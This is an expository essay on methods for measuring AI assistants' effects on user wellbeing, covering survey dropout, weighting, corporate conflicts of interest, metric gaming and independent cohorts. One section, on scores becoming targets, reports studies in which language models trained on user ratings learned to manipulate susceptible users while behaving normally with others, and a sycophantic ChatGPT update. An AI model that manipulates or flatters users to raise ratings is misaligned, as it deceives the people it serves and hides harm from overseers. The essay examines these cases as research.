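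Czeisler, Wiley and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering survivorship bias in longitudinal mental health surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 4,039 American adults in April 2020 and invited them to up to three more surveys. Among the 939 who completed all four, the share with symptoms of anxiety fell from 16.4% in April to 11.1% in June. Among the 141 who answered only in April and June, the share was 31.3% in April and 33.9% in June. An analysis of only those who completed every survey would have shown a recovery. People who developed symptoms of anxiety between the first two surveys also had 68% higher odds of lower participation in the later ones. This is the harder case, in which people leave because they have got worse.

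Sometimes happier people are more likely to drop out of a study. In *Living with AI Companions*, 1,182 people answered the first survey and 439 answered again about a year later. Heavier users were less likely to return, and so were happier people, with about 27% lower odds for each additional standard deviation of wellbeing. Because happier people dropped out more, comparing the first-round average for everyone with the second-round average for those who returned would have exaggerated any decline in wellbeing.

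Much of the loss had little to do with Character.AI. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the site that recruited them, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Of the roughly 480 who remained, 439 (about 92%) came back. Keeping in touch may matter more than persuading people to answer. Czeisler and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which researchers repeatedly tried to reach people, and mental health at the start didn't predict who dropped out.

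### Weighting, former users and bounds

Weighting makes some people's answers count for more, so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics. Each person's weight is

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose daily users make up 30% of an assistant's users but 80% of the people who answer. Each daily user gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, and everyone else gets 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. If daily users average 7.2 and the others 6.2, the plain average is 7.0 and the weighted average is 6.5. The weighted average is noisier, because 20% of the respondents now account for 70% of it. With these weights, 1,000 answers are about as informative as 390 unweighted ones.

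Weighting assumes that within each group, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Czeisler and colleagues tested this by weighting each set of respondents to match the American population by gender, age and ethnicity. Even so, 24.3% of those who answered only once had symptoms of depression in April, compared with 15.9% of those who answered all four times. A company can also weight by hours of use, which outside researchers usually can't do, but weighting can't represent a group in which nobody answered.

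The company should also invite people who have stopped using the assistant. The simplest way is to ask users, when they join the study, for permission to contact them later outside the product. Of the 439 people who returned in *Living with AI Companions*, 108 had quit, and the researchers kept them in the main analysis with their chatbot use recorded as zero. A survey inside the app would have missed this quarter of the returning sample. The company would still have to assume that former users who reply resemble those who don't, which is doubtful if some left angry and others forgot about the app.

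*Living with AI Companions* also used a Heckman correction, which first estimates each person's chance of returning and then adds a term based on that estimate to the analysis of wellbeing. In principle, this can correct even for unmeasured reasons for dropping out. It works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other link to their wellbeing. The number of tasks people had completed on Prolific is a plausible candidate because it strongly predicted who came back, but nobody can prove that it has no other link to wellbeing.

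Calculating bounds on the average requires fewer assumptions. Suppose 40% of invited users answer and give an average of 7.0 out of 10. If everyone else would have answered 0, the true average is 0.40 × 7.0 = 2.8, and if they would all have answered 10, it is 2.8 + 0.60 × 10 = 8.8. This range is valid as long as the answers given are accurate, but it is too wide to be much use. If the company assumes that the missing people's average is within one point of the respondents', the range shrinks to between 6.4 and 7.6.

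A more helpful question is often how different the people who didn't answer would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If comparable non-users average 6.7, the company's users seem to be 0.3 points better off. That advantage disappears if the 60% who didn't answer average 6.5, only half a point below those who did. To learn whether this is likely, the company can choose some of them at random and pay them to answer a single question. This still misses anyone who refuses the money, but it gives the company data on some of the people whose answers it would otherwise have to guess.

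### What a report has to disclose

To judge the sample, a reader needs to know:

- who was eligible, where and when the invitation appeared, and whether it reached former users
- how many people received the invitation, started, finished and answered each later round
- how wellbeing and use at the start differed between those who stayed and those who left
- which characteristics the weights used, how large the largest weight was, and the result without weights
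- for experience sampling, when the prompts came, how long people had to answer, and how response varied by time of day and over the study

The number of people invited matters as much as the number who answered, because without it readers can't tell whether most people answered or hardly any. Czeisler and colleagues report that 4,042 of the 6,548 eligible people who received an invitation (61.7%) completed the first survey.

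The response rate also depends on what counts as a response. Bouchan and colleagues counted a prompt as answered only if the person completed at least two questions, because some people might tap one answer just to silence the reminders. A company can also raise its reported response rate by leaving out people who rarely answered. If 80 people answer 80% of their prompts and 20 people answer 10%, the true rate is 66%, but leaving out those 20 raises it to 80%. Stone and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the rate both for everyone who took part and for the people in the final analysis, along with how much it varied between people.

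## Conflict of interest when the company measures its own effects

A company can disclose all of this and still have a stake in the answer. The phrase "conflict of interest" often covers three problems that need different remedies:

- The assistant's owner gains from a good result.
- The score may become a target for the people who design the product.
- One model may serve as product, interviewer and analyst, so that its errors agree with each other.

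Conflict of interest is a separate problem from using the same model to interview people and score their answers. A charity that used Claude for both jobs in a study of Claude users would gain nothing from a good result, but Claude would still make the same errors in the scoring as in the interviews. A company could avoid those shared errors by hiring human interviewers and analysts, but it could still withhold a bad result.

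### Where a company can tilt a study

A company can tilt a result without falsifying anything, starting with what it counts. In *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), school districts that sued Meta and other social media companies contrast two of Meta's figures on suicide and self-harm. Meta told the public that at most 0.05% of content broke its rules on the subject. Its internal survey of nearly 250,000 users in 2021 found that 6.7% had come across such material in the past week. The districts call the public figure misleading, but both figures could be correct. If each post has a 0.05% chance of breaking the rules, then for someone who sees 139 posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one that does is

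1 − 0.9995¹³⁹ ≈ 6.7%

Most parents would want to know the higher figure, but Meta was free to publish the lower one.

The company also chooses the sample, and it has little reason to pay to find people who stopped using the product. It chooses the comparison too, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that experiments often ask people to take a short break from a platform. Harm that built up over years is unlikely to disappear in a few weeks, so such experiments can understate it. A company can also change the product during the study. While Meta and academic researchers were studying the 2020 US election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on the platform. The published papers did not mention this at first.

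A company analyzing its own data can set different standards of proof for benefits and harms. Researchers usually test an effect with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Meta study of benefits to wellbeing that accepted any p-value below 0.1. In the election research, leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of tests raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers judged the effect not significant. Even the corrected value would have met the standard Meta used for wellbeing. Each standard is defensible, but a company that uses the lenient one for benefits and the strict one for harms will find more benefits.

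The number of outcomes matters too. Suppose an assistant has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the company's favour, so the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

A company that studies its own users also decides whether to publish the results. The clearest evidence of how this can mislead readers comes from medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008) compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's records of 74 trials. The regulator had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were reported as not positive. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. The comparison was possible only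 because the regulator had a list of all the trials, and nobody has such a list for AI companies' studies of their users.

### How sponsorship goes with results

Lundh and colleagues pooled the evidence on drug and device studies in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked. If half of the other studies found this, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap, so a reader can't rule out bias by confirming that a study was competently done. Part of the gap may be innocent, since companies may test mainly the products they expect to succeed.

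Social media research often has ties to industry that readers cannot see in the published articles. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such ties in 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified them from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

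These figures show how common ties are but not whether they changed any results. The definition is broad, since an article counts if even one author has a tie, and only 21% of individual authors had one. The differences between topics are more suggestive of influence. Ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the worry that company support steers research away from the product and toward its users. In research on mental health, the share of articles with ties was close to the overall rate.

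AI companies have also begun to fund outside research. Anthropic has launched a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, which also gives grantees access to its models and technical support. Grantees work independently and publish openly, which is a real safeguard, but by the journals' standards they would still need to disclose the company's support.

### Meta's deactivation study

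Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes Project Mercury, an experiment much like the trials in which people give up AI. Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in a court filing by school districts, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta then called off the research and never published the result.

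Meta replied that the study was a flawed pilot. According to LegalReader, the company argues that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after they stopped using it. In *Allegations against Meta*, Morris calls this an argument about expectation effects and notes that some Meta staff disagreed with it.

Meta's objection is scientifically reasonable, because people's expectations can affect both how they feel and what they report. But it would apply equally if people had felt worse without Facebook, and it is a reason to run a better study rather than abandon the research. Meta could have asked people beforehand what they expected, then checked whether those who expected no benefit also improved. The public can't judge how flawed the pilot was, because the account of it comes from quotations that Meta's opponents selected.

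The courts have not settled the matter either. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the judge refused to dismiss one Kentucky district's claims before trial. In a separate case brought by US states, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found genuine disputes over whether Meta's public statements about addiction were false (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). That case went to trial in August 2026, but Meta settled before a jury could decide it, agreeing to pay 47 states $17 billion and add safety features for children (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

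### When the score becomes a target

A company that uses its wellbeing measure to improve its product may ruin the measure, even if it publishes every result. Apart from random noise, the score is the sum of users' actual wellbeing and the measure's bias, so a product change can raise the score by increasing the bias, without improving wellbeing.

Suppose that raising wellbeing by w points takes effort of A × w², and raising bias by b points takes effort of B × b², so that each further gain is harder than the last. For a given amount of effort, the score is highest when

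b / w = A / B

If it takes a company four times as much effort to raise users' wellbeing as to raise the bias in its wellbeing score, bias will rise four times as much as wellbeing. When the score goes up by 0.5 points, 0.4 points will be bias and 0.1 will be real improvement.

It is probably much easier to bias users' answers upward than to improve their wellbeing. A designer can make the assistant warmer just before it asks about wellbeing, or have it ask after a task has gone well, but an assistant has only a small influence on most people's wellbeing.

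Nobody has to intend this. Companies routinely test versions of a product on random groups of users and keep the one that scores best. Suppose the versions' effects on wellbeing have a standard deviation of 0.05 points, their effects on bias have one of 0.15, and the two are unrelated. The share of the winner's advantage that is real will be, on average,

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.15²) = 10%

A version that lowers wellbeing by 0.2 points and adds 0.5 points of bias will beat a version that changes nothing.

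Facebook's measures of engagement had a similar problem. In an internal document that the school districts quote, a Meta employee observed that people could reasonably use the angry reaction to show that they disliked a post. Facebook's ranking system nevertheless gave that reaction four times the weight of a "like", so complaints about a post counted in favor of showing more posts like it.

Experiments show that language models can learn to exploit their users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-like conversations. The models learned to manipulate users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average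 over all users would hardly have changed. Using another model to filter out bad training examples helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar trade-off in models trained to win over simulated audiences. On a social media task, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Simulated people may be easier to fool than real ones, but training on real people's ratings has also caused problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that made it flatter people. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

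These cases involved ratings and engagement. A life satisfaction score would be harder for a model to influence in one conversation. A company can guard against the problem by keeping its main wellbeing measure away from the team that tunes the product, and by asking some users the same questions outside the product. If scores rise inside the product but not outside it, the company has probably increased the bias in its measurement.

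### One model in several roles

Researchers often check a label by having a second reader repeat it. This works because two independent readers rarely make the same mistake. Suppose an interviewer and an analyst each misjudge whether a person is lonely in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, they will agree in 82% of cases, and about 1% of those agreements will be wrong. Now suppose that both are the same model, and that the analyst repeats 60% of the interviewer's errors:

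| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| They disagree | 18% | 8% |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

The two roles now agree more often, but an agreement is more than five times as likely to be wrong, so the higher agreement rate is a misleading sign of reliability.

Using another company's model is only a limited safeguard, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

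When the same model labels two things, shared errors can also make them look related. Researchers at Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, using data from Anthropic, found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. But Claude had judged both its own warmth and the user's feelings from the same transcript, and it may rate both too highly when an exchange is friendly. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) cautions that the tool had been validated only for identifying topics, not for judging users' emotional states or the model's behaviour.

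These errors can also make the company look worse. According to the appendix, Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question requires Claude to find fault with every conversation, it will find fault with good ones. Changing who owns the study would not correct this, but a measure from outside the model would help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had Claude estimate how long coding tasks would take people, compared such estimates with times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. The equivalent for wellbeing is to compare the model's labels with what people report on a plain form.

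### Why companies should still do this research

Only the company has the full logs. Anthropic points out that outside researchers rely on the analyses that companies choose to publish or on public collections of chats, which overrepresent casual use. A company can also run experiments on its own product that no university could, and it can act on the results.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check the choices behind a result, but it does not make the result false. Some companies publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic, for example, reported that users rated disempowering chats favourably. Users' wellbeing can also serve a company's long-term interests. According to a 2023 Instagram presentation quoted in the June 2026 court order, teenagers who felt that social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app.

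But a company that can act may not do so. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a former Meta data scientist's testimony that Meta rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's take-a-break reminder by default because of the effect on its core metrics.

Publicity may also discourage companies from doing research. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior Meta analyst testified that the company should not release its user research because people would misinterpret it. If critics punish only the companies that look for harm, other companies will learn to avoid such research. A duty to publish that applied to every company would remove the advantage of keeping findings private.

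### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration: publishing the plan before the study | Changing outcomes or tests after seeing the answers | Private trial runs, and the decision to do the study |
| Joint study with academics | Interpreting the results alone | Approval of the design and access to data |
| Release of data | Mistakes in the analysis that nobody can check | What goes into the released data |
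| Outside analysis on the company's systems | Choosing the questions and writing the conclusions | Collecting and filtering the data |
| Independent data holder | Seeing the answers first and then burying them | Which logs it hands over |
| Audit | A false account of how it handled the data | Anything outside the auditor's brief |

Preregistration takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is a weaker safeguard for a company than for a university, because the company already has the logs and can look at the result before registering a plan. Studies can also depart from their registered plans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that one of the preregistered election studies disclosed about three dozen departures.

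Joint studies bring in outside academics, who have their own reputations to protect. In the election project, however, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics also couldn't control how Meta presented the results. Just Security accused the company of a self-serving distortion that much of the news coverage repeated.

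When a company releases its data, outside researchers can repeat the analysis, but they can't easily tell what is missing. Meta gave researchers a large dataset through a programme called Social Science One. Several papers using it came out before anyone discovered that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate.

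An independent data holder, such as a university archive or a statistical office, would address more of the problem. Users would send their survey answers straight to it, the company would send the logs, and the holder would link the two and publish the agreed results whatever they showed. It could also limit the company to occasional totals, which would be of little use for tuning the product. The main obstacles are cost and the privacy risk of copying logs of personal conversations. None of these safeguards corrects a model's shared errors unless someone also compares its labels with people's own answers.

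### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

Anthropic tested outside analysis with the Oxford lab, METR and Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups received only categories, descriptions and counts, never the conversations themselves. Their contracts let Anthropic review the work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that could help people misuse Claude, but otherwise the groups could publish whatever they found.

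The groups therefore had considerable freedom over their questions and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the steps in between. It chose partners it already knew, paid for the data collection, ran it on its own servers and checked every category before passing it on. It altered or withheld categories covering 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations, mainly because they described ways around Claude's safeguards, and it gave the groups its reasons. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading categories. That was probably the right decision, but outsiders can't verify it.

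The groups could not read the chats to catch such errors. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic released the exact outputs that the groups received, so others can check the analysis from that point on. It also had a team at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the data. The team did not succeed, but its audit covered privacy and did not check whether the categories were right.

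The Stanford group found that people handed over consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, although earlier research had suggested they kept such tasks for themselves. This shows that outsiders can learn something new from such an arrangement. It is less suited to measuring wellbeing, because each study drew a new sample of conversations and did not follow the same people over time. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not decided how far to expand it.

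### What the law requires

The main legal duties concern particular dangers more than wellbeing. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services, describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and use evidence-based methods to measure those thoughts. The office will publish the data. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it can rise when more users are in danger or when a company makes its classifier more sensitive. The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service.

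In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harm that companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers. Such an order requires companies to answer the commission, but not to publish their studies or let anyone repeat them.

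The European Union's Digital Services Act goes furthest in giving outside researchers access to company data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by national regulators can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including serious harm to mental wellbeing. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. The platforms and search engines must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the act. These rules apply only to services designated by the European Commission, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a smaller companion app can refuse a request even if its users are more vulnerable.

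## Following people over time without the company

Researchers can study a company's users without its data or permission. They can recruit a cohort, a fixed group of people, and survey them repeatedly over months or years about their AI use and their lives. This takes longer than a pop-up survey, but the company doesn't control the questions or the publication of the results.

### How an independent cohort works

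The researchers recruit from the whole population, including people who don't use AI. About half of American adults use AI chatbots and about a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). A representative cohort of 4,000 American adults would include about 2,000 non-users.

The first round should take place before people start using AI, or soon afterwards. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether heavy users were already different. Zhao and colleagues point out that the effects of starting to use AI will become harder to study as non-users become scarce. In Slovenia, 80% of internet users were using generative AI in May 2026, up from 51% in 2025, according to the University of Ljubljana's Center for Social Informatics. If an existing panel asked about life satisfaction before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, researchers can use those answers as a baseline and only need to add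 questions about AI.

The researchers repeat the same questions at fixed intervals. Pew changed its question about chatbot use in 2026, so comparisons with its earlier figures need some care. The researchers also keep surveying people who stop using AI, as *Living with AI Companions* did.

A cohort still can't rule out confounding, in which something else, such as losing a job, affects both AI use and wellbeing. Results also arrive slowly. *Living with AI Companions* collected its data between September 2024 and May 2026, and someone who reported the same amount of use in both rounds may have been talking to very different models.

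### Lonely people may turn to AI

If heavy users of AI are lonelier than other people, AI may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Surveying people only once can't rule out the second possibility, which is called reverse causation.

The best-known example is a survey of 20,847 American adults, which Perlis, Gunning and colleagues published in January 2026 as *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. It measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale from 0 to 27, where a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. After adjustment for factors such as age and income, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, so the gap did not grow with heavier daily use. Daily users had 29% higher odds of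 at least moderate depression.

The survey could have produced the same data if depression made people slightly more likely to use AI and AI had no effect on depression. Before any adjustment, about 12.5% of people with at least moderate depression used AI daily, compared with about 9.6% of everyone else. The researchers say their results fit either causal direction equally well, or neither.

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought mental health support from it. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had done so.

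*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, published by the same team in May 2026, used earlier survey rounds, from June 2024 to January 2025. It treated people's AI use at the start as if it were the treatment in a randomised trial, then compared their depression scores at follow-up. People who used AI at least several times a week scored 0.18 points lower than the rest (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). An average increase of one point is therefore unlikely, though the two studies divided users differently and this one covered only a few months.

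Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people who started the study (16.3%) returned for follow-up, which weakens the result. If people whom AI had made depressed were less likely to return, the study would have missed the harm. Still, the researchers suggest that confounding may explain the earlier findings, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*.

### Comparing people with themselves

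With several rounds of data, researchers can compare each person with themselves at other times. The usual model is

wellbeing = personal constant + b × use + period effect + error

The personal constant covers everything about a person that stays the same during the study, such as temperament or a habit of marking high numbers. The period effect covers whatever shifts everyone's answers in a given round, such as a recession. Researchers want to estimate b, the change in wellbeing that goes with one more unit of use.

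Suppose Ana uses an assistant for one hour a day and rates her life at 8.0, while Ben uses it for three hours and rates his at 6.0. Comparing the two suggests that each hour costs a full point. A year later, Ana still uses it for one hour and gives 7.9, while Ben uses it for five hours and gives 5.7. Ana's use hasn't changed, so the model treats her fall of 0.1 as the period effect. Ben fell by 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for his two extra hours:

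b = (−0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = −0.1

The estimated harm from an hour of use is now a tenth of the first estimate, because most of the difference between Ana and Ben was there from the start.

This method controls for every stable difference between people, including unmeasured ones, but not for things that change at the same time as use. If Ben went through a break-up and started talking to the assistant in the evenings, b would still be −0.1 even if the assistant had no effect on him. Researchers can ask about break-ups, but they can't ask about everything, and only random assignment accounts for the rest. Reverse causation is also possible, since Ben may have started using the assistant more because he was already unhappy.

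The model also assumes that b, the effect of an hour of use, is the same in every round. A new version of an assistant could change b, and the period effect wouldn't absorb that change because the new version affects only the assistant's users. Researchers should record which products people use and estimate b separately for different periods.

### Which change comes first

A cross-lagged model predicts each person's loneliness and AI use in one survey round from their loneliness and AI use in the round before. If earlier use predicts later loneliness among people who started out equally lonely, use may be contributing to it. Earlier loneliness may also predict later use, in which case lonely people are probably turning to AI.

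The simple version of this model mixes changes within a person with lasting differences between people. A newer version, used in *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness*, adds a constant for each person's usual level of each variable. It can then test whether someone who uses the internet more than they usually do later becomes lonelier than they usually are. This requires at least three rounds of data.

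Accounting for each person's usual level can change the conclusion. *Beyond access*, a study of older adults in China, found that those who consistently used the internet for fewer purposes were also consistently more depressed (correlation strength 0.56). But departures from a person's usual range of internet use did not predict their depression in the next round (estimate −0.01, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10).

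Surveys spaced too far apart can also miss short-lived effects. In the Chinese study, people's range of use and their depression did move together within the same round, so an effect may have appeared and faded before the next survey. Suicidal thoughts can rise and fall quickly, so *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* recommends measuring them and chatbot use often enough to capture these changes.

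A cross-lagged model can show which change tends to come first, but the earlier change may not have caused the later one. For example, a slowly worsening illness might lead someone to start using a chatbot in spring, when they can no longer go out much, and make them lonely by autumn.

### What the independent studies found

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) is the most informative study so far on the direction of the link between chatbot use and loneliness. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered all four times. In each round, between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially, for example for company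 or for advice on life decisions.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation and with a broader measure of social connection. On the single question, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their social use of chatbots felt more isolated later. On the broader measure, less connected people also turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

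The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because only the first result held for both measures. The broader measure is more stable, so it may change too slowly to show an effect within four months. But the single-question measure is noisier, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

A Japanese study, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), followed 3,533 adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier and had lower wellbeing, but this link did not appear in changes over the six months. Using ChatGPT for programming predicted a decline in wellbeing, though not through loneliness. The study tested at least seven kinds of use, so this result needs confirmation.

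*Living with AI Companions* reports that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, but this finding is hard to interpret. How intensively people used Character.AI at the start had no significant direct link to their wellbeing about a year later (−0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use). The negative link was indirect. People who used the app more intensively at the start tended to use it more intensively at follow-up, and that later use was linked to lower wellbeing. This indirect link was also small, at −0.03. The researchers measured later use and later wellbeing in the same survey, so people who had become unhappy during the year may have used the app more as a result. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link, but all these answers came from that same survey.

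Studies of AI use at work also mostly find little or no association with wellbeing. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) used Finnish data from 2018 to 2023 and found no systematic association between how intensively people used AI and their job satisfaction. Most of that period came before ChatGPT was released, though.

Researchers can also follow people through their public posts. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a two-year study of Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which use coincided with more signs of distress in their language. This method covers a long period without relying on the company, but it includes only people who post, and they may post mostly when something is on their mind.

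A small average effect could also result from two larger effects that partly cancel out. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes how a supportive chatbot may comfort lonely students while also making them more anxious about talking to real people.

### Panels that already ask about AI

Long-running panels could produce better evidence, but Gnambs, Griese and Zinn (2026) note in *The German Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* that large socio-economic panels have rarely asked people about AI. The researchers developed a short set of questions for such panels and tested it on 1,084 people. Each person answers only some of the questions, to save time. The set covers experience with AI and attitudes to it in work, healthcare and education, so a wellbeing study would still need to ask about companionship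 and hours of use.

Researchers in Germany have made some progress. The country's National Educational Panel Study asks adults and a cohort recruited in fifth grade how often they use AI, and LIfBi's *Successful call for modules* (2026) announced further questions on subjects such as trust. According to the science news service idw, the planned questions on use covered tasks such as writing, translating and programming. GESIS's *DigiVox* module asks a German panel about AI knowledge, use and attitudes, with questions taken from a Swiss panel so that researchers can compare the two countries.

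Pew Research Center asked its standing US panel about AI in February (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). In June, it asked the panel whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for loneliness or depression. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (Yam, 2026) reports that more people said they hurt than said they help. These are opinions about other people's wellbeing, so they can't replace asking users how they are. Researchers on the longitudinal Self & Technology study asked adults in six European countries about "chatbot friends" in 2023, according to PsyPost. A panel is useful here only if researchers ask the same people about both AI use and wellbeing in several rounds.

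### Small effects and inaccurate reports of use

The effects in these studies are small, so a cohort has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r, a study needs roughly (2.8 / r)² people. For a correlation of 0.05, that is

(2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 3,100

These people also have to stay in the study. In Folk and Dunn's study, about 46% of participants answered all four surveys. At that rate, a cohort would need to start with almost 6,900 people to end with 3,100 complete records.

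Inaccurate reports of use make matters worse. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If the errors are random, then

observed slope = true slope × reliability

Suppose each extra hour of use really lowers wellbeing by 0.10 points, and self-reported use has a reliability of 0.4. The survey will show

−0.10 × 0.4 = −0.04

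More than half of the effect disappears. The correlation also shrinks, so detecting a true correlation of 0.05 would now take about 7,800 people (3,100 / 0.4).

Comparing people with themselves can make this problem much worse, because real use often changes less between rounds than the errors do. If the errors in different rounds are independent,

reliability of change = (reliability − correlation between rounds) / (1 − correlation between rounds)

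If people's reports of their use have a reliability of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.3 between two rounds, the change in reported use has a reliability of only 0.14. The true slope of −0.10 would then appear as −0.014. The slope shrinks less if people misjudge their use by the same amount each time, because subtracting one round from the other removes that error along with the personal constant.

The reliability of 0.4 is an assumption, but people do estimate their screen time poorly. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of estimates were within 5% of the logged time. It adds that studies linking heavy screen time to lower wellbeing have typically relied on these estimates, while logged time usually shows little or no correlation with wellbeing.

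One possible reason is that the errors are not random. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites a review in which less accurate reports were associated with more depression, more loneliness and lower life satisfaction. If unhappy people mainly overestimate their use, a survey will show a harmful effect where none exists, and dividing by the reliability will exaggerate it.

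People also misremember what they use AI for. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's accounts of their use with their donated chat histories. Having the AI make decisions ranked third in people's accounts but first in their chats, while having it help them deliberate ranked second in their accounts but second to last in their chats. People may report how much they use AI more accurately. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis, found that surveys gave usable estimates of how much people used ChatGPT, though it compared groups and could not check individual answers.

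### A cohort that donates its logs

The best design combines an independent cohort with usage logs that its members donate. Researchers recruit and survey people as before, then ask those who use AI to download their history from each assistant and share it, or to install software that records their use. The company provides the download but doesn't choose the participants or see their survey answers.

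A study of American adolescents has already combined surveys with phone records. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared 495 adolescents' reports of their social media use with data from a tracking app. Both measures were weakly associated with behaviour problems, but only the adolescents' own estimates for the past year were associated with symptoms such as anxiety and depression (0.05). With surveys alone, researchers would have found that link without learning that the phone records did not support it.

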